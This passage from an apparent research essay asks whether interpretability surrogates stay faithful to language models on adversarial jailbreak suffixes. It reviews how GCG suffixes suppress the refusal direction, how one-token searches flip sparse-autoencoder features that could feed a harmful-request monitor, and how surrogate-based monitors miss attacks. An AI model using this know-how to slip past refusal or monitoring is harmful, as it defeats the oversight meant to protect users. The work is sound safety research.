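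Suppose an attention head contributes to the refusal direction in proportion to the attention it gives to a harmful request. On ordinary harmful prompts, it gives the request between 60% and 80% of its attention, and its contribution is ten times that share, or 6 to 8. A surrogate that replaces the head's output with a constant 7 is off by at most 1 on these prompts. If a suffix cuts the head's attention to the request to 10%, the real contribution falls to 1 while the surrogate's remains 7. The surrogate correctly identifies the head as important for refusal, but it wrongly predicts that the model will refuse.

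A more flexible surrogate could avoid this error by computing the attention weights itself, but it might still omit the connection through which a suffix acts. Someone studying refusal on plain requests would find that information flows from the harmful words to the template tokens. If they kept only that connection, the surrogate could not represent a suffix's influence. Knockout experiments on ordinary text would not reveal the omission, because those prompts contain no suffix.

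Sideways movement, at right angles to r, could cause a different kind of error. In the two-dimensional example, the harmful and harmless averages both sit at 1 on this sideways axis, because they differ only along r. The suffix moves the request from −1 to 4. A surrogate trained only on vectors between, say, −1 and 3 would have to extrapolate, and we couldn't tell from its training data whether it does so correctly.

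Not every surrogate would fail. In Arditi and colleagues' test, the refusal alignment with the suffix was about the same as for harmless requests. A simple surrogate that uses this alignment late in the network and predicts compliance whenever it is low could get the suffix right. One that predicts the alignment from the words of the request would probably get it wrong. The input is unusual because it combines a harmful request with the alignment of a harmless one, and a surrogate is at risk if it has to reproduce the steps between the request and the alignment.

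Kervadec and colleagues also found that machine-made prompts activate different feed-forward units from human-written ones, which suggests that the model processes gibberish partly through different components. Their prompts retrieved facts rather than suppressing refusals, so the two findings may describe different effects. If attack suffixes also activate different units, a surrogate built from ordinary text could lack some components and misrepresent the ones it includes.

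It is also unclear how unusual the magnitudes are. The suffixes' dominance is 1.5 times the level for other text, but this figure compares typical cases, and some ordinary prompts may reach the same level. Determining whether a surrogate has to extrapolate would require comparing the suffixes with the full range of ordinary prompts, including the code and misspellings that perplexity filters often flag.

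Another reason for caution is that these studies tested suffixes on small models. Ball and colleagues' largest was Vicuna-13B, from 2023, and Ben-Tov and colleagues' main results come from a model with about 2 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in much larger models, but they studied the effect of a suffix only in their smallest. Many newer systems also write out their reasoning before they answer. The template tokens then come before the reasoning rather than directly before the answer, so the model has more chances to return to the harmful request after the suffix first takes effect.

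## Do surrogates that match on ordinary text fail on unusual or searched inputs?

The studies of how adversarial suffixes work did not build surrogates. Other researchers have looked for inputs on which surrogates disagree with the original network and found many, a lot of them in ordinary text. There is much less evidence on adversarial suffixes, and the closest test did not first check that its surrogate matched the original on ordinary text.

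### Simplified transformers on new kinds of input

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on strings of brackets, which make it easy to control how a test input differs from the training data. Every opening bracket needs a closing bracket of the same type, and pairs can sit inside other pairs. The nesting depth at any point is the number of brackets still open. The two-layer network learned from 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket and a maximum nesting depth of 10. In the tests, it had to choose the right closing bracket when the matching opening bracket was at least ten positions back.

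An attention head in the second layer does most of this work by finding the most recent bracket that is still open. It compares a "query" vector for the current position with a "key" vector for each earlier position and gives the most weight to the best match. Friedman and colleagues made three surrogates by simplifying this step:

- One keeps only the few dimensions along which the keys and queries vary most.
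- Another replaces each key and query with the nearest of a small set of typical vectors.
- The last leaves the vectors alone but gives all the attention to the single best match.

The researchers used 1,000 training strings to choose the dimensions and the typical vectors. The best-match surrogate needed no data.

With four of the original 32 dimensions, the surrogate agreed with the network nearly 100% of the time on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training. On new patterns, the network was still almost always right, but the surrogate disagreed with it much more often. On strings nested more deeply than those in training, the network was right about 75% of the time, and at depths 11 and 12 a surrogate with eight dimensions failed in some cases that the network got right.

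The best-match surrogate was faithful in every test except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better than the network and would have led people to overestimate the network's performance. The eight-dimension surrogate would have led them to underestimate it.

The low-dimensional surrogate probably has poor fidelity because the strongest dimensions carry only coarse information. One of them mainly separates odd depths from even depths. Finer differences, such as between depth 4 and depth 6, account for less of the variation, so the surrogate loses them and tends to attend to a bracket an even number of places too early. This loss can look harmless in the data used to build the surrogate. Suppose the vectors in that data spread evenly from −10 to 10 along one dimension and from −0.1 to 0.1 along another. Dropping the second dimension keeps 99.99% of the variance, but if a new kind of string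 has a value of 5 on that dimension, the surrogate treats it as zero.

However, the near-perfect agreement comes from unusually easy inputs. There are so many possible long bracket patterns that they almost never repeat, so the test strings with familiar patterns all had at most 30 tokens. Friedman and colleagues also drew fresh strings in the same way as the training data. Almost all of these had new patterns, and the results were nearly identical to those for long strings with unseen patterns. The low-dimensional surrogate was therefore already less faithful on typical strings.

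The researchers then tested larger networks trained on Java functions to predict the next character of code. They simplified one attention head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, using only cases that the original network got right. The simplified networks matched the original more often on new Java functions than on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go, and the difference was statistically significant at every level of simplification.

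The gap was small when the network was predicting spaces or Java's reserved words, which are often predictable from nearby text, and largest when it was predicting words that had appeared earlier in the function. Simplifying one head that helps copy such words, by keeping 16 of its 64 dimensions, reduced agreement on them to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages.

Not every change of input widened the gap. Agreement was about the same on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. A separate task was to turn simple instructions into commands. Combining a verb with other words when the training data had shown it only on its own made no clear difference there, and longer commands made a small difference. A surrogate seems to get worse when the new input depends on a detail that the simplification removed,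 which not all unusual inputs do.

These networks are tiny, and the researchers simplified only one part of each at a time. They warn that simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger gaps. None of the inputs came from a search for failures.

### Published circuits on ordinary sentences

A low average error can hide a few very large ones. For this reason, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the inputs on which three published circuits did worst. Each circuit covers one narrow task:

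- Indirect objects: GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" with the other person's name.
- Greater-than: the same model reads that an event lasted from the year 1694 to 16–, and completes the second date with a later year.
- Docstring: a four-layer model reads a Python function and names the next parameter that the function's description should cover.

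Running a circuit on its own requires substitute values for the rest of the network. The researchers used resample ablation to supply them. They first ran the full network on a "corrupted" sentence from the same template as the original, "clean" sentence. Then they ran it on the clean sentence, but gave every connection outside the circuit the value it had on the corrupted one. If the circuit contains everything that matters for the task, the choice of corrupted sentence should hardly affect the output.

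For each task, they drew 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted sentences and paired every clean sentence with every corrupted one, for a million pairs. For each pair, they computed the KL divergence between the network's next-token probabilities and the circuit's. They also ran a version with more closely matched sentences, as in the circuits' original tests.

| Circuit | Pairing | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
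|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | Any with any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Indirect objects | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Any with any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Any with any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

If the network is nearly certain of the next word and the divergence is measured with natural logarithms, a divergence of 5.15 means that the circuit gives that word a probability of about 1 in 170. A divergence of 14.64 means about 1 in 2.3 million.

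The sentence about Tiffany and Sean produced the maximum of 14.64. The network continued it with "Tiffany", while the circuit's top prediction was "them". The sentence is ordinary English and fits the template earlier researchers used to find and test the circuit. A surrogate can therefore fail badly even on the kind of text it was tested on.

The indirect-object circuit did especially badly when the gift was a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the network outside the circuit respond to romantic contexts but are mostly inactive in others. This is a guess, and the test used only eight objects, so the circuit could also do badly on others. If the guess is right, an average can hide a missing component that matters only on a small share of inputs.

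The maximums in the table are probably too low because the pairs were a random sample. The researchers give a formula for the sample size needed to bound a chosen percentile, but a random sample can't rule out a rare input with much higher divergence. A search for inputs that increase the divergence might find one.

### How the pairing affects the figures

The high averages depend heavily on which corrupted sentence is paired with which clean one. In the original test of the indirect-object circuit, the paired sentences had the same place and object and differed only in the names, so the parts outside the circuit still carried the right information about everything except the names. If any sentence can be paired with any other, those parts may carry information about a garden and a drink when the clean sentence mentions a house and a basketball.

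Matching the sentences reduces the mean divergence for indirect objects by a factor of about nine, but it reduces the maximum by only 40%. The maximum is then 15 times the mean, compared with about three times when any pair is allowed. For docstrings, matching reduces the maximum by 17%. The standard way of testing these two circuits therefore makes their typical performance look much better, but very large failures remain.

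Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the looser pairing by arguing that the published explanation of the circuit does not mention the place or the object. According to that explanation, some attention heads detect names, some detect that a name appears twice, and others suppress the repeated name. If the explanation is complete, swapping a house for a garden in the rest of the network should do no harm.

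Part of the divergence may come from the test itself, because mixing activations from two sentences can put the network into a state that no single sentence would produce. The docstring results suggest that this matters, since seven of the ten worst pairs used the same corrupted function. One of that function's parameters was called "file", and the circuit often predicted that name although it did not appear in the clean function. Most of the extreme cases therefore come from one unlucky choice of corrupted input, though they still show that something outside the circuit influences the answer.

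The matched results are harder to explain away because they are failures at the task the circuit is supposed to explain. In all ten of the worst matched examples that the paper lists for indirect objects, the network's top prediction was the person receiving the gift, while the circuit's was the person giving it.

For the greater-than circuit, by contrast, the size of the KL divergence did not show whether the circuit and the network had the same first choice. When any pair was allowed, the divergence was above 5 in all ten of the worst cases, yet the first choices always matched. With matched pairs, the divergence never exceeded 0.60, but the first choices differed in six of the ten worst cases. For a start year of 1520, for example, the network's first choice was 1530 and the circuit's was 1521, both acceptable answers. Whether such a disagreement matters depends on whether the surrogate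 needs to reproduce the network's probabilities, its first choice or only some correct answer.

### One-token searches against sparse autoencoders

Random sampling tends to miss rare failures. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) instead adapted GCG, the search that produces gibberish suffixes, to look for inputs that change which features activate in a sparse autoencoder. The experiments used autoencoders for two sizes of Gemma 2 and for Llama-3-8B.

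The search could replace one token of a text or add one at the end, and it scored candidate tokens by their effect on the features. To measure the overlap between two texts, the researchers listed the most active features for each and computed the share that appeared in both lists. They chose pairs of texts on different subjects, such as a business headline and a sports headline, whose initial overlap was below 30% (35% for the smallest model).

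One version of the search looked for changes that made a text's features resemble those of the unrelated text in the pair, and changing a single token nearly doubled the overlap. Another looked for changes that altered the features as much as possible, and only 20% to 30% of the original features remained on the list. These figures are averages over attacks on every position in the text, so the effect does not depend on finding one especially sensitive word.

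The search could also target single features. It switched over 60% of the selected features on or off, and about 90% when the aim was to switch them off. It consistently failed to switch on the features that were initially least active, probably because many features in trained autoencoders never activate.

Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the language model's activations to test whether its internal representations had changed as much. Each probe classified texts on one broad yes-or-no question, such as whether a request was harmful or whether a film review was positive. The share of texts that a probe misclassified rose by at most 4.5 percentage points after the attack, and by 2.3 points or less in 11 of 12 tests. The researchers conclude that the attacks do not substantially alter the model's internal representations.

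That conclusion goes further than the probes can support. An autoencoder computes its features only from the model's activations, so the features can't change unless the activations do. A probe measures one property of those activations, so it can still identify a text as being about business when much else about the text's representation has changed. The autoencoder's features may have reflected a real change that the probes were not designed to detect.

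Another possible explanation is that tiny changes in the activations caused large changes in the features. Suppose a feature counts as active only when its value is above 1. A drop from 1.02 to 0.98 switches it off, although the network's activations have barely changed. If many features are near their thresholds, a small shift can substantially change which features are active. Comparing how much the activations changed with how much the features changed would help to distinguish these explanations.

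Li and colleagues compared lists of features. They did not feed the reconstructed activations back into the model to see whether its outputs stayed the same, so the experiment does not directly test fidelity. A surrogate's feature list could be unstable even though the surrogate still reproduces the model's behaviour, if several different lists lead to similar reconstructions. But the experiment does undermine the use of those lists as a readable summary of what the model is processing, for example in a monitor that looks for a feature associated with harmful requests.

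### Does a one-token change preserve the meaning?

The search results are worrying only if the texts still mean roughly the same thing. Li and colleagues assume that they do, and they state the assumption formally. Let d(x, y) be the number of token changes needed to turn text x into text y, and let c(x, y) be the difference in meaning between them. Then, for some positive constants L₁ and L₂:

L₁ · d(x, y) ≤ c(x, y) ≤ L₂ · d(x, y)

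For a single changed token, d is 1, so the difference in meaning must lie between L₁ and L₂. The upper limit is useful only if L₂ is small, which is doubtful because adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning. An L₂ large enough to cover such cases no longer guarantees that one-token changes are minor. The lower limit requires every replacement to change the meaning by at least L₁, but a perfect synonym would not change it at all.

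Replacing one token can change the meaning of a short text. The news headlines had 5 to 10 tokens, so one token was 10% to 20% of the text. In some of the published examples, the search replaced important words. In a request for help with a financial crime, it replaced the verb with the name of a cryptocurrency. In a business headline that was matched to a sports headline as its target, it replaced the word for what a company sells with a word about defence. Part of the increased overlap in that case could reflect a real shift towards sport.

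Other examples support Li and colleagues' reading. In one, the search added the name of a programming tool to the end of a complete sentence, and the overlap with the original features fell to about 20%. A person would probably assume the extra word was a mistake and understand the sentence as before. When the researchers asked the models to summarise altered texts, the summaries rarely mentioned the inserted token.

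The paper's best evidence on this question is a control that used synonyms. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. On average, the versions kept between 66% and 73% of the original features, depending on the model. None of the selected features switched on or off.

So even harmless rewording removes about 30% of the entries from the overall list of features. The search disrupts the list considerably more, and it can switch individual features that synonyms leave unchanged. But the synonym control does not show how much of the extra disruption comes from the search's precision and how much from the change in meaning. Replacing the same word with an ordinary but unrelated one, without a search, would have separated the two.

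### Adversarial suffixes on a surrogate

None of these studies used suffixes that make a chatbot comply with harmful requests. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026) used them to test a defence. The researchers inserted a sparse autoencoder at one layer of each of six open models, so that every later layer worked from the reconstructed activations, and changed nothing else. Each modified model is therefore also a surrogate for the original, and the experiment measures how well it predicts the original's response to an attack.

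The researchers ran GCG separately on each original model and on each copy with an autoencoder, then tested the resulting suffixes on both. The table gives the percentage of about 218 harmful requests that got a harmful reply.

| Model | No suffix: original | No suffix: copy | Suffix from original: original | Suffix from original: copy | Suffix from copy: original | Suffix from copy: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
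| Gemma-2-2B | 13.8 | 8.3 | 53.2 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.6 | 1.8 | 77.3 | 9.2 | 31.2 | 38.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 52.8 | 33.5 | 74.8 | 38.5 | 27.1 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.8 | 26.1 | 49.5 | 22.5 | 26.1 | 14.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.6 | 10.1 | 43.1 | 18.1 | 42.7 | 5.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.6 | 16.1 | 53.2 | 9.6 | 23.9 | 16.1 |
| Overall | 30.9 | 16.0 | 59.4 | 17.5 | 26.8 | 23.2 |

Suffixes found on the original models worked 59.4% of the time on those models and 17.5% of the time on the copies, a difference of 42 percentage points. Predictions based on the copies would have greatly underestimated how often the suffixes worked on the originals. The originals and copies could disagree on more than 42% of requests, because requests that succeed only on a copy offset those that succeed only on an original.

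Part of this difference would arise with any second network, because the search adjusted each suffix to work on the original. The study's transfer results help show how large that part is. A suffix found on one original model had a median success rate of 8.75% on a different original model. On the copy of its source model, the median was about 14%, compared with 53% on the source model itself. By this measure, the copy behaved more like an unrelated model than like its source, even though the two differ at only one layer.

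The copy and the original also disagreed when the suffixes were found on the copy. For Llama-3.3-70B, these suffixes worked on only 5.5% of requests to the copy but on 42.7% of requests to the original, twice the rate without a suffix. For Gemma-2-27B, they reduced the original's rate from 52.8% to 27.1%. Searching the surrogate was therefore an unreliable way to find the original's weaknesses.

However, the copies already differed from the originals on readable text. Without any suffix, harmful requests succeeded 30.9% of the time on the originals and 16.0% on the copies, so the mismatch was not limited to gibberish. Saiyed and colleagues do not report how closely the copies' next-token probabilities matched the originals' on everyday text, and the copies may have been poor surrogates in general. A copy that gives less coherent answers would also produce fewer harmful ones, regardless of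 how it processed the suffix.

A second attack, BEAST, gives some reason to doubt that the result is general. BEAST builds suffixes without gradients, and the suffixes it found on the original models succeeded 20.4% of the time on those models and 9.4% on the surrogates. This 11-point gap is smaller than the gap for plain requests. The suffixes were weak, since the original models gave harmful replies less often with them than without. The surrogates seem to have failed most on the suffixes that worked, which matter most to an attacker.

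The size of the disagreement depended on how many features the autoencoder used and where it was placed. On Gemma-2-9B, only 0.9% of the original model's suffixes worked with an autoencoder that used about 11 features at a time. With about 310 features, the rate rose to 21.2%, still far below the original's 77.3%. Position had a larger effect, with a rate of 0.9% at layer 5 and 51.4% at layer 35 of 42. An error near the end of the network has fewer later layers to affect, which may explain part of the difference. Saiyed and colleagues propose instead that an early autoencoder interrupts the attack before the model has fully formed the features the attack depends on.

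They also argue that successful suffixes share a small set of features. Pairs of attack suffixes scored 0.36 on average, where 1 means identical lists of active features, while an attack suffix and random text scored 0.09. But pairs of random texts scored 0.33. These scores show that the autoencoder represents the two kinds of text differently, but they give little reason to think that attack suffixes are unusually alike, or that a surrogate could represent them well by adding a few missing features.

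### Surrogates without a direct test

A transcoder, a newer type of surrogate, learns to imitate one layer's calculation using a small number of readable features at a time. Researchers replace all such layers with transcoders to build a "replacement model", which they use to trace how a network reaches its answer.

Researchers tend to check these surrogates on ordinary inputs. For example, *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 feed-forward layers of an image generator with transcoders and compared the two versions' pictures on ten prompts. The replacement kept the layout and style but lost some fine detail, and the paper concludes that this is faithful enough for studying circuits. This comparison cannot show what would happen on an input chosen to make the versions differ. Li and colleagues expect transcoders to have the same weaknesses as the autoencoders they attacked, because neither is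 trained for stability, but they did not test this.

No published study appears to have run adversarial suffixes through a replacement model of a language model. This is less certain for polynomial approximations and distilled networks. The closest case is Meade and colleagues' fine-tuned copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was no simpler than the original.

A surrogate could therefore plausibly match a language model closely on ordinary text and still fail on a working suffix, but this is untested. A direct test would first measure the surrogate's fidelity on everyday prompts, including code, misspellings and plain harmful requests. It would then run the surrogate and the original on the same suffixes, some found by searching on the surrogate and some on the original, and on random strings of the same length. If the surrogate did much worse on the working suffixes than on the random strings,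 the strangeness of the input alone could not explain the failure.

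## What does average agreement show when an attacker chooses the input?

Average agreement weights each input by how often it occurs. If a surrogate agreed with a language model on nearly all everyday text, its errors on gibberish would hardly affect the average, because gibberish rarely arrives. The dismissal argument relies on this rarity to conclude that the errors hardly matter. But an attacker can choose inputs regardless of how common they are, and a small number of these requests can produce more disagreements than all the ordinary traffic combined.

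### Average and worst-case disagreement

Let D(x) be 1 if the surrogate and the network disagree on input x, and 0 if they agree. Let P(x) be the probability that an ordinary request is x. Let R be the set of attacker-reachable inputs, meaning those that an attacker can find within some budget and deliver past the system's filters. Two different quantities describe the surrogate's errors:

average disagreement = Σ P(x) · D(x), summed over ordinary inputs

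worst-case disagreement = max D(x), over all x in R

The average is the share of ordinary requests on which the two models disagree. The worst case is 1 if they disagree on even one input in R, and 0 otherwise. With a graded measure such as KL divergence, the worst case is the largest error on any input in R.

A low average limits the error on a single input, but the limit is looser for rarer inputs. No term in the sum can exceed the total, so D(x) is at most the average divided by P(x). If the average is one in a billion, the limit for a greeting that makes up one request in a thousand is one in a million, so D must be 0 and the models agree. A string of 20 tokens with a perplexity of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10⁶⁰ under the language model. If ordinary users send it about that rarely, the limit with the same average is 10⁵¹. D is never above 1, so this limit doesn't show whether the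 models agree on the string.

### The distribution inside a fidelity score

The scheme in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which averages a surrogate's error over questions about the network, makes this dependence explicit. With μ for the distribution of questions and D for the error in an answer, the risk of a surrogate e is:

L_μ(e) = E[ D( q(C), S_e(q) ) ], with q drawn from μ

Here q(C) is the correct answer to question q, and S_e(q) is the surrogate's answer. C is the network together with a distribution of inputs, which represents the behaviour researchers want to explain. The score therefore depends on both the distribution of questions and the distribution of inputs they concern. Common scores, including the accuracy of a probe and the faithfulness of a circuit, are special cases of this formula. A claim that a circuit is "95% faithful" is incomplete without a description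 of the inputs used to measure it.

The paper's smallest example shows how much the weights matter. A network has one input, X, either 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the network outputs 1 if either part is 1. A surrogate that keeps A and fixes B at 0 gives the right output on every ordinary input, because A equals X. But if a researcher forces B to 1, the network outputs 1 whatever X is, while the surrogate still outputs X, which is wrong when X is 0.

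Suppose that X is 0 half the time, and that μ contains only questions about ordinary behaviour and about this one intervention. The surrogate's risk is one in two million if the intervention has a weight of one in a million, and one quarter if it has a weight of one half, even though the surrogate and its mistake are the same in both cases.

In this network, only an intervention can separate A from B, since no input affects one without the other. A language model allows more ways to separate its components. If a suffix acted on only one of two parallel pathways, it might have the same effect as the researcher's intervention, and the attacker would decide how often that happened.

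### What sampling can certify

Researchers can't check every ordinary input, so they test a sample. If the true disagreement rate is r, the chance that n independent tests all show agreement is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for r gives about 3/n. If a million tests on ordinary inputs show no disagreement, researchers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3 in a million.

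Drug-safety specialists use the same "rule of 3" to set an upper limit on how often a side effect occurs when it never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that not seeing a side effect does not show that a drug is free of it, and that the limit can be much higher than the real frequency.

The limit is fairly weak for a busy system. At 10 million requests a day, a rate of 3 in a million would mean 30 disagreements a day. Lowering the limit to 1 in a billion would take about 3 billion tests without a disagreement.

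When disagreement can be measured by size, researchers can instead ask how large it gets on nearly all inputs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, who tested published circuits on ordinary sentences, prove a bound for this case. They sort the sampled disagreements by size and use the value at a slightly higher percentile of the sample as an upper bound on the percentile of interest. For the 99th percentile, with a margin of 0.005 and 95% confidence, they need 1,049 samples, and the bound is the sixth largest value. It is too low only if fewer than six samples come from the 1% of inputs with the largest disagreement, where about ten would be typical. The result does not limit how large the disagreement can be within that 1%.

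The samples also have to be independent. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest a cautious count of only 1,000 independent samples for their million pairs, because many of the pairs shared a sentence. With the same margin, this gives about 93% confidence for the 99th percentile.

Both bounds also assume that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the test inputs. Suppose a surrogate fails only on a kind of input that makes up 2 in a million ordinary requests. It has about a 14% chance of passing a million tests without a disagreement. An attacker who knows about that kind of input can send only that kind and get a disagreement every time. The bound still holds for ordinary requests, but it does not apply to the attacker's. Even without an attacker, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso expect circuits to do worse after minor changes in the inputs.

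Some methods can extrapolate beyond the sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test query draws an unwanted behaviour from a model. They fit a trend to the ten highest probabilities and extend it to larger numbers of queries. In this trend, the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

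Suppose, using invented figures, that the highest probability of a behaviour on any one query is 1 in 10⁶ among 100 queries and 1 in 10⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the highest probability will be about 1 in 460 among 10,000 queries and 1 in 60 among 100,000. A behaviour that looked negligible in a small test can therefore become fairly likely on the worst query of a large deployment.

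When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast risks across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Researchers could probably forecast a surrogate's largest disagreements in a similar way. But the method assumes that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and the misuse experiments covered only adversaries who do not adapt their queries to the model. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt.

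### An invented day of traffic

If a system receives 10 million requests a day and its surrogate disagrees with the network on one ordinary request in a billion, we should expect one disagreement every 100 days. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arithmetic for harmful replies. With a million queries a day, a failure with a probability of one in a million happens about once a day.

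Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker whose string causes disagreement half the time. If the attacker sends 1,000 requests a day, we should expect 500 disagreements a day. The surrogate still agrees with the network on 99.995% of all requests, so its average agreement would look excellent even when measured on real traffic that includes the attacks.

The general formula for N requests a day is:

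expected disagreements = N · [ (1 − a) · r + a · s ]

Let a be the attacker's share of requests, r the disagreement rate on ordinary text, and s the disagreement rate on the attacker's requests. The attacker causes most of the disagreements once a · s is larger than about r. In this example, that happens when a reaches 2 in a billion, or one attack request every 50 days.

The dismissal argument's second premise is true in this example. The system almost never receives unnatural strings, since 9,999 of every 10,000 requests are ordinary. But the conclusion does not follow, because the disagreement rate on the remaining requests is 500 million times the rate on ordinary ones. An input's rarity is a reason to ignore it only if the error on it is not larger by a similar factor.

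The premise is also less stable than it looks, because someone who learns of a working adversarial string can within a day raise the share of inputs that come from attackers.

### Why a guided search finds what sampling misses

Suppose exactly one of the roughly 10⁹⁴ possible strings of 20 GPT-2 tokens makes the surrogate and the network disagree. Random guessing would almost certainly never find it. But if each correct token, on its own, moved the network's output slightly toward disagreement, a search could settle one position at a time. Trying all 50,257 tokens in each of the 20 positions would take only about a million tests.

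Real searches are harder than this, because the effect of one token depends on the others, and GCG often stops at a string far from the best. But a real search doesn't have to find a single winning string, because many different suffixes can work. It does better than random sampling because it uses each result, including near misses, to choose the next candidate.

Angell and colleagues measured the benefit of guidance on a related problem, which was to estimate how often a model gives a harmful reply to a fixed prompt. If the answer is once in 10,000 replies, 500 ordinary samples will usually contain no harmful reply at all. Angell and colleagues therefore sample from a version of the model that they have altered to be less safe, using the refusal direction. They then correct for the alteration by weighting each harmful reply:

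estimate = (1/k) · Σ [ p(xᵢ) / u(xᵢ) ] · h(xᵢ)

The sum runs over k sampled replies. For reply xᵢ, p is its probability under the original model, u is its probability under the unsafe version, and h is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if not. Suppose every harmful reply is 1,000 times as likely under the unsafe version. About 50 of the 500 samples will be harmful, and each adds 1/1,000 to the sum, so the estimate is about 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. In the experiments, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

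The weights let researchers look where the failures are and still report how rare they are. An attacker only needs to find a failure and can skip the weighting. In principle, researchers could also weight results on ordinary prompts to estimate the disagreement rate on an attacker's prompts. But weights can only rescale results that are in the sample, so this doesn't work if the sample contains no attack strings.

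Jones and colleagues raise two objections to searching for rare failures. A search can find cases too rare ever to arise in practice, and it can miss others because it looks at the wrong kind of input or gets stuck on a poor solution. The first objection supports the dismissal argument when only developers are searching, but if an attacker can run the same search, a string's rarity among ordinary queries is a poor guide to whether the model will receive it.

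The second objection applies to failed searches, which do not prove that no bad input exists. A successful search does prove that the worst case is at least as bad as the input it found. Sampling gives upper limits, but only for the distribution sampled. Neither searching nor sampling can guarantee that a surrogate is faithful on every input an attacker can reach.

### Why agreement on every string is too strict

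Requiring a surrogate to agree with the model on every possible string would rule out nearly every surrogate without helping anyone choose between them. A surrogate that fails on one string in 10⁹⁴ would get the same worst-case score as one that fails on half of all ordinary prompts.

It would also count failures that nobody will ever see. A computer testing a billion strings a second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10²⁶ of them, a tiny fraction of the total.

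Restricting the worst case to inputs an attacker can reach avoids both problems, but it is hard to determine which inputs those are. The set grows when search becomes easier or someone publishes a working string, and shrinks when a company adds a filter. To make the question manageable, researchers can fix the search method, the budget, the filters and the attacker's access to the network, then report the share of search runs that find a disagreement.

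The rule of 3 also applies to these runs. If 300 independent runs all fail, the method's success rate per run is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. That may not be low enough, because at a 1% success rate, an attacker who ran the method 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. This bound also applies only to the method the researchers ran.

Researchers could include the strings from such a search in μ and compute an ordinary fidelity score. This would be a useful measure of the surrogate's performance on those attacks. But the framework in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* excludes systems without a fixed input distribution, and an attacker who reacts to each new filter keeps changing the distribution. A good score on last year's strings therefore might not hold for this year's.

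### What the traffic example does not establish

The example shows that rarity in ordinary use is not enough reason to dismiss a disagreement, though it doesn't show that an attacker can find, deliver or exploit any particular one. The figure of 500 assumes that the attacker already has a string that gets past the filters and causes disagreement half the time. The studies of surrogates did not test any of these assumptions on a deployed chatbot, and the figure is sensitive to all of them.

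| Change to the invented example | Attack disagreements per day |
|---|---|
| None | 500 |
| Filters stop 99% of the attacker's requests | 5 |
| The string causes disagreement 1% of the time instead of 50% | 10 |
| The attacker sends one request in 10 million instead of one in 10,000 | 0.5 |
| All three changes | 0.0001 |

With any one of these changes alone, the attacker still causes at least 50 times as many disagreements as ordinary traffic, which causes 0.01 a day. With all three, the attacker causes a hundredth as many as ordinary traffic does. Disagreements on unnatural prompts can therefore be negligible in practice, but showing this requires evidence about searches and filters as well as about ordinary users.

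The count also gives every disagreement equal weight. The 500 might come from a single string sent 1,000 times, which the company could block once it noticed. They might also be harmless. An attacker usually wants a harmful reply from the network and doesn't care whether a surrogate predicts it, unless the surrogate is part of the system's defences. The count will also leave out some successful attacks, because the surrogate predicts the network's replies to them correctly.

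## Which disagreements on unnatural inputs can be set aside?

Studies of transfer show that strange strings can make real networks do things that matter. But these studies compare networks with each other, not with surrogates, so they can't show that a particular surrogate fails to match its network on those strings, or that such a failure would matter.

Suppose a suffix makes two networks, A and B, comply with a harmful request. A's surrogate might correctly predict that A complies. It might instead predict a refusal, which would be a serious error if the surrogate were used as a safety monitor. On most other gibberish, A might ask the user to rephrase while the surrogate predicts a slightly different request to rephrase, and that disagreement could be set aside. The suffix's success on B is a reason to test A's surrogate on strange inputs, but we can't infer from it which of these results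 to expect.

### Outcomes and purposes

Whether a disagreement matters depends partly on which model misbehaves:

- In a missed danger, the network misbehaves but the surrogate predicts acceptable behaviour.
- In a false alarm, the surrogate misbehaves, or predicts misbehaviour, but the network does nothing wrong.
- In a harmless difference, the outputs differ but both are acceptable.

(If both misbehave, the surrogate has predicted the danger, and differences in detail seldom matter.)

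It also depends on what people use the surrogate for.

| Purpose | Missed danger | False alarm | Harmless difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining behaviour on ordinary text | Ignore if the claim covers only ordinary text | Same | Same |
| Monitoring live traffic | Serious if an attacker can send the input | Blocks a request or wastes a reviewer's time | Ignore |
| Supporting a safety guarantee | Refutes the guarantee if it covers the input | Makes the guarantee less useful | Counts if it exceeds the promised tolerance |
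| Finding weaknesses | Leaves a weakness undiscovered | Costs one check on the network | Ignore |

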